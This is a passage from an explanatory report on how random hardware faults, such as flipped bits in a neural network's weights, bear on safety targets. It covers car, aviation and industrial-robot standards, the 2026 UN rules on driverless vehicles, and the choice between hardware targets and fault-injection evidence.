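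Radiation tests can measure the fault rate itself, which fault injection cannot. Suppose, again with invented counts, that a chip makes 10 errors while 10 billion neutrons pass through each square centimetre, or one error per billion neutrons. At sea level, roughly 13 energetic neutrons cross each square centimetre every hour, so the chip would make about 13 errors per billion hours, or 13 FIT. With only 10 errors observed, the true rate could be anywhere from about 6 to 24 FIT.

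A beam also hits control logic and other circuits that an injection program may not be able to reach, as the sudden collapses of the ODIN chip suggested. But a beam test doesn't show which circuit failed, and it provides little information about ageing, low voltage or factory defects. In the invented example, it would have measured the rate of brief errors well but missed the defects that cause nearly all the hazards.

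### What the standards require for cars

ISO 26262 is the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, and its current edition dates from 2018. Under it, engineers grade each hazard from A (lowest) to D (highest) by how badly it could hurt people, how often the car is in a situation where it matters, and how easily the people involved could avoid the harm. Unwanted steering in a driverless car would probably be graded D, because nobody is at the wheel to correct it.

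For grade D, the rate at which random hardware failures violate a safety goal, such as "no unwanted steering", should be below 10 FIT. In the example car, brief errors contribute 10 FIT, wrong weights 1 and defective circuits 10, for a total of 21 FIT, about twice the target. The figure of 8.6 FIT is below the target only because it is multiplied by the chance that the car is in a dangerous situation. The grade already takes into account how often that happens, so the maker should not multiply by that chance again.

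The standard also defines a fault-tolerant time interval, the shortest time between a fault and a possible hazardous event if no safeguard acts. The car must detect the fault and react to it within this interval. Zhao and colleagues' car took an average of 1.32 seconds to leave its lane, but some runs were quicker, so the interval would have to be shorter than that. ISO 26262 applies to the chip that runs a neural network as it does to any other, but a maker cannot learn from its hardware targets which wrong weights steer the car off the road, or how quickly.

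ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), addresses the question more directly. Its scope expressly includes random hardware errors of AI elements, and it lists a trained network as an example. It adapts ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions and extends ISO 21448 to cover the mistakes of a network that works as built, such as failing to recognise a pedestrian in an unusual costume. Its approach to safety analysis concentrates on these mistakes.

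ISO says AI has too many uses in cars, and changes too fast, for it to set detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk. Each maker has to build a safety argument for its own project, so it must decide how many bits to flip, in which layers and in what traffic, and what result is good enough. ISO's document is a Publicly Available Specification, which ranks below a full international standard, and ISO has listed it for revision since February 2026.

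### The United Nations rules on driverless cars

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle rules approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. The two texts have the same technical requirements but differ legally. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vendor Autocrypt, countries write Global Technical Regulation No. 26 into their own law and may let makers certify their own cars. Under UN Regulation No. 185, an authority approves the vehicle type, and other participating countries recognise the approval.

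Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July 2026, and it will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object by then. The European Union already has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), whose current version dates from March 2026.

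According to Autocrypt, a driving system under the UN rules must be at least as safe as a competent human driver. Makers must show this mainly through a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a collection of regulatory documents, confirm that the drafts rely more on the safety case, the maker's safety management and monitoring after sale than on tests with a fixed pass mark.

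The draft guidance covers failure situations, which include damage to a running network, alongside normal and critical driving. Two weeks before the vote, a proposal to amend the global regulation also dealt with how makers describe the system's response to failures, whether by a fallback, redundancy, different kinds of system or switching off automated functions. Such a description shows that a fallback exists, but the maker needs evidence to show that it starts before a corrupted weight takes the car out of its lane. Where approval is required, an authority assesses that evidence.

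The rules also require a recorder that stores data from around the time of safety-related events. A restart erases a flipped bit, and the recorder could preserve evidence of it, but only if the maker also stores memory-error counts and failed checksums. The working group has asked to draft amendments to both texts by January 2029, and could use them to make such records compulsory.

### Aircraft and industrial robots

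The European aviation regulator, EASA, issued the second version of its guidance on machine learning in 2024. It covers systems that assist or work with a person; EASA left more autonomous systems for later. The guidance also assumes that engineers have trained the network beforehand and frozen its weights, so it excludes learning during flight, as on NASA's F-15. A fault that changes a weight also breaks this assumption, and the maker has to deal with it in the ordinary safety assessment of the aircraft's computers. The usual limit there for a catastrophic failure of an airliner is one in a billion flight hours, or 1 FIT. Little of this applies to small drones, which people can fly within sight without prior authorisation in Europe's lowest-risk category.

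The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, sets reliability requirements for safety functions such as emergency stops and speed limits. The neural network that chooses the arm's movements need not meet these requirements if it performs none of these functions. A common requirement is performance level d, which allows between 100 and 1,000 dangerous failures per billion hours, at least ten times the limit for the highest grade in cars.

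This division works well for a fault that makes the arm move too fast, because a separate circuit stops the arm. It works less well for the bit flips that reversed a gripper's open-or-close command, because the arm could drop its load without exceeding any speed limit. The builder of the robot cell has to foresee this in the risk assessment and add a safeguard, such as a gripper that cannot open while carrying a load over a walkway.

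### Hardware targets or evidence about the network

A maker can meet a hardware target without knowing anything about the network. In the invented example, faults occur at 1,090 FIT. If safeguards caught 99.1 per cent of them, fewer than 10 FIT would remain, and the car would meet the target even if every remaining fault changed the steering. The claim would also hold for a new version of the network if the safeguards worked as well with it.

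Evidence about the network goes out of date sooner. How many errors a network masks depends on its weights, so a maker that releases a new network every month would have to repeat its injection tests every month. If Airbus is right about the A320, new software can also expose a weakness in old hardware, so a low hazard rate from an earlier network would be a poor reason to leave a memory unprotected.

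One reason to test the network is that the 99.1 per cent figure depends on assumptions about how hardware fails. Google found about ten times as many defective chips as the industry expects, and duplication doesn't catch a corrupted weight that both circuits read. A calculation that assumes independent, well-understood failures misses both problems. Fault-injection tests can reveal when one fault defeats both the network and its safeguard, and they are the only practical way to find out how soon a wrong weight leads to a hazard.

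For a car, the safety claim should probably rest mainly on the hardware target, with fault-injection tests used to find where the claim fails. If weaker hardware protection were allowed because a network masked most faults in simulation, the claim would depend on a number that changes with every update. A 27-gram drone has no room for a second computer, so its maker has little choice but to rely on the network's own fault tolerance and keep the drone away from people.
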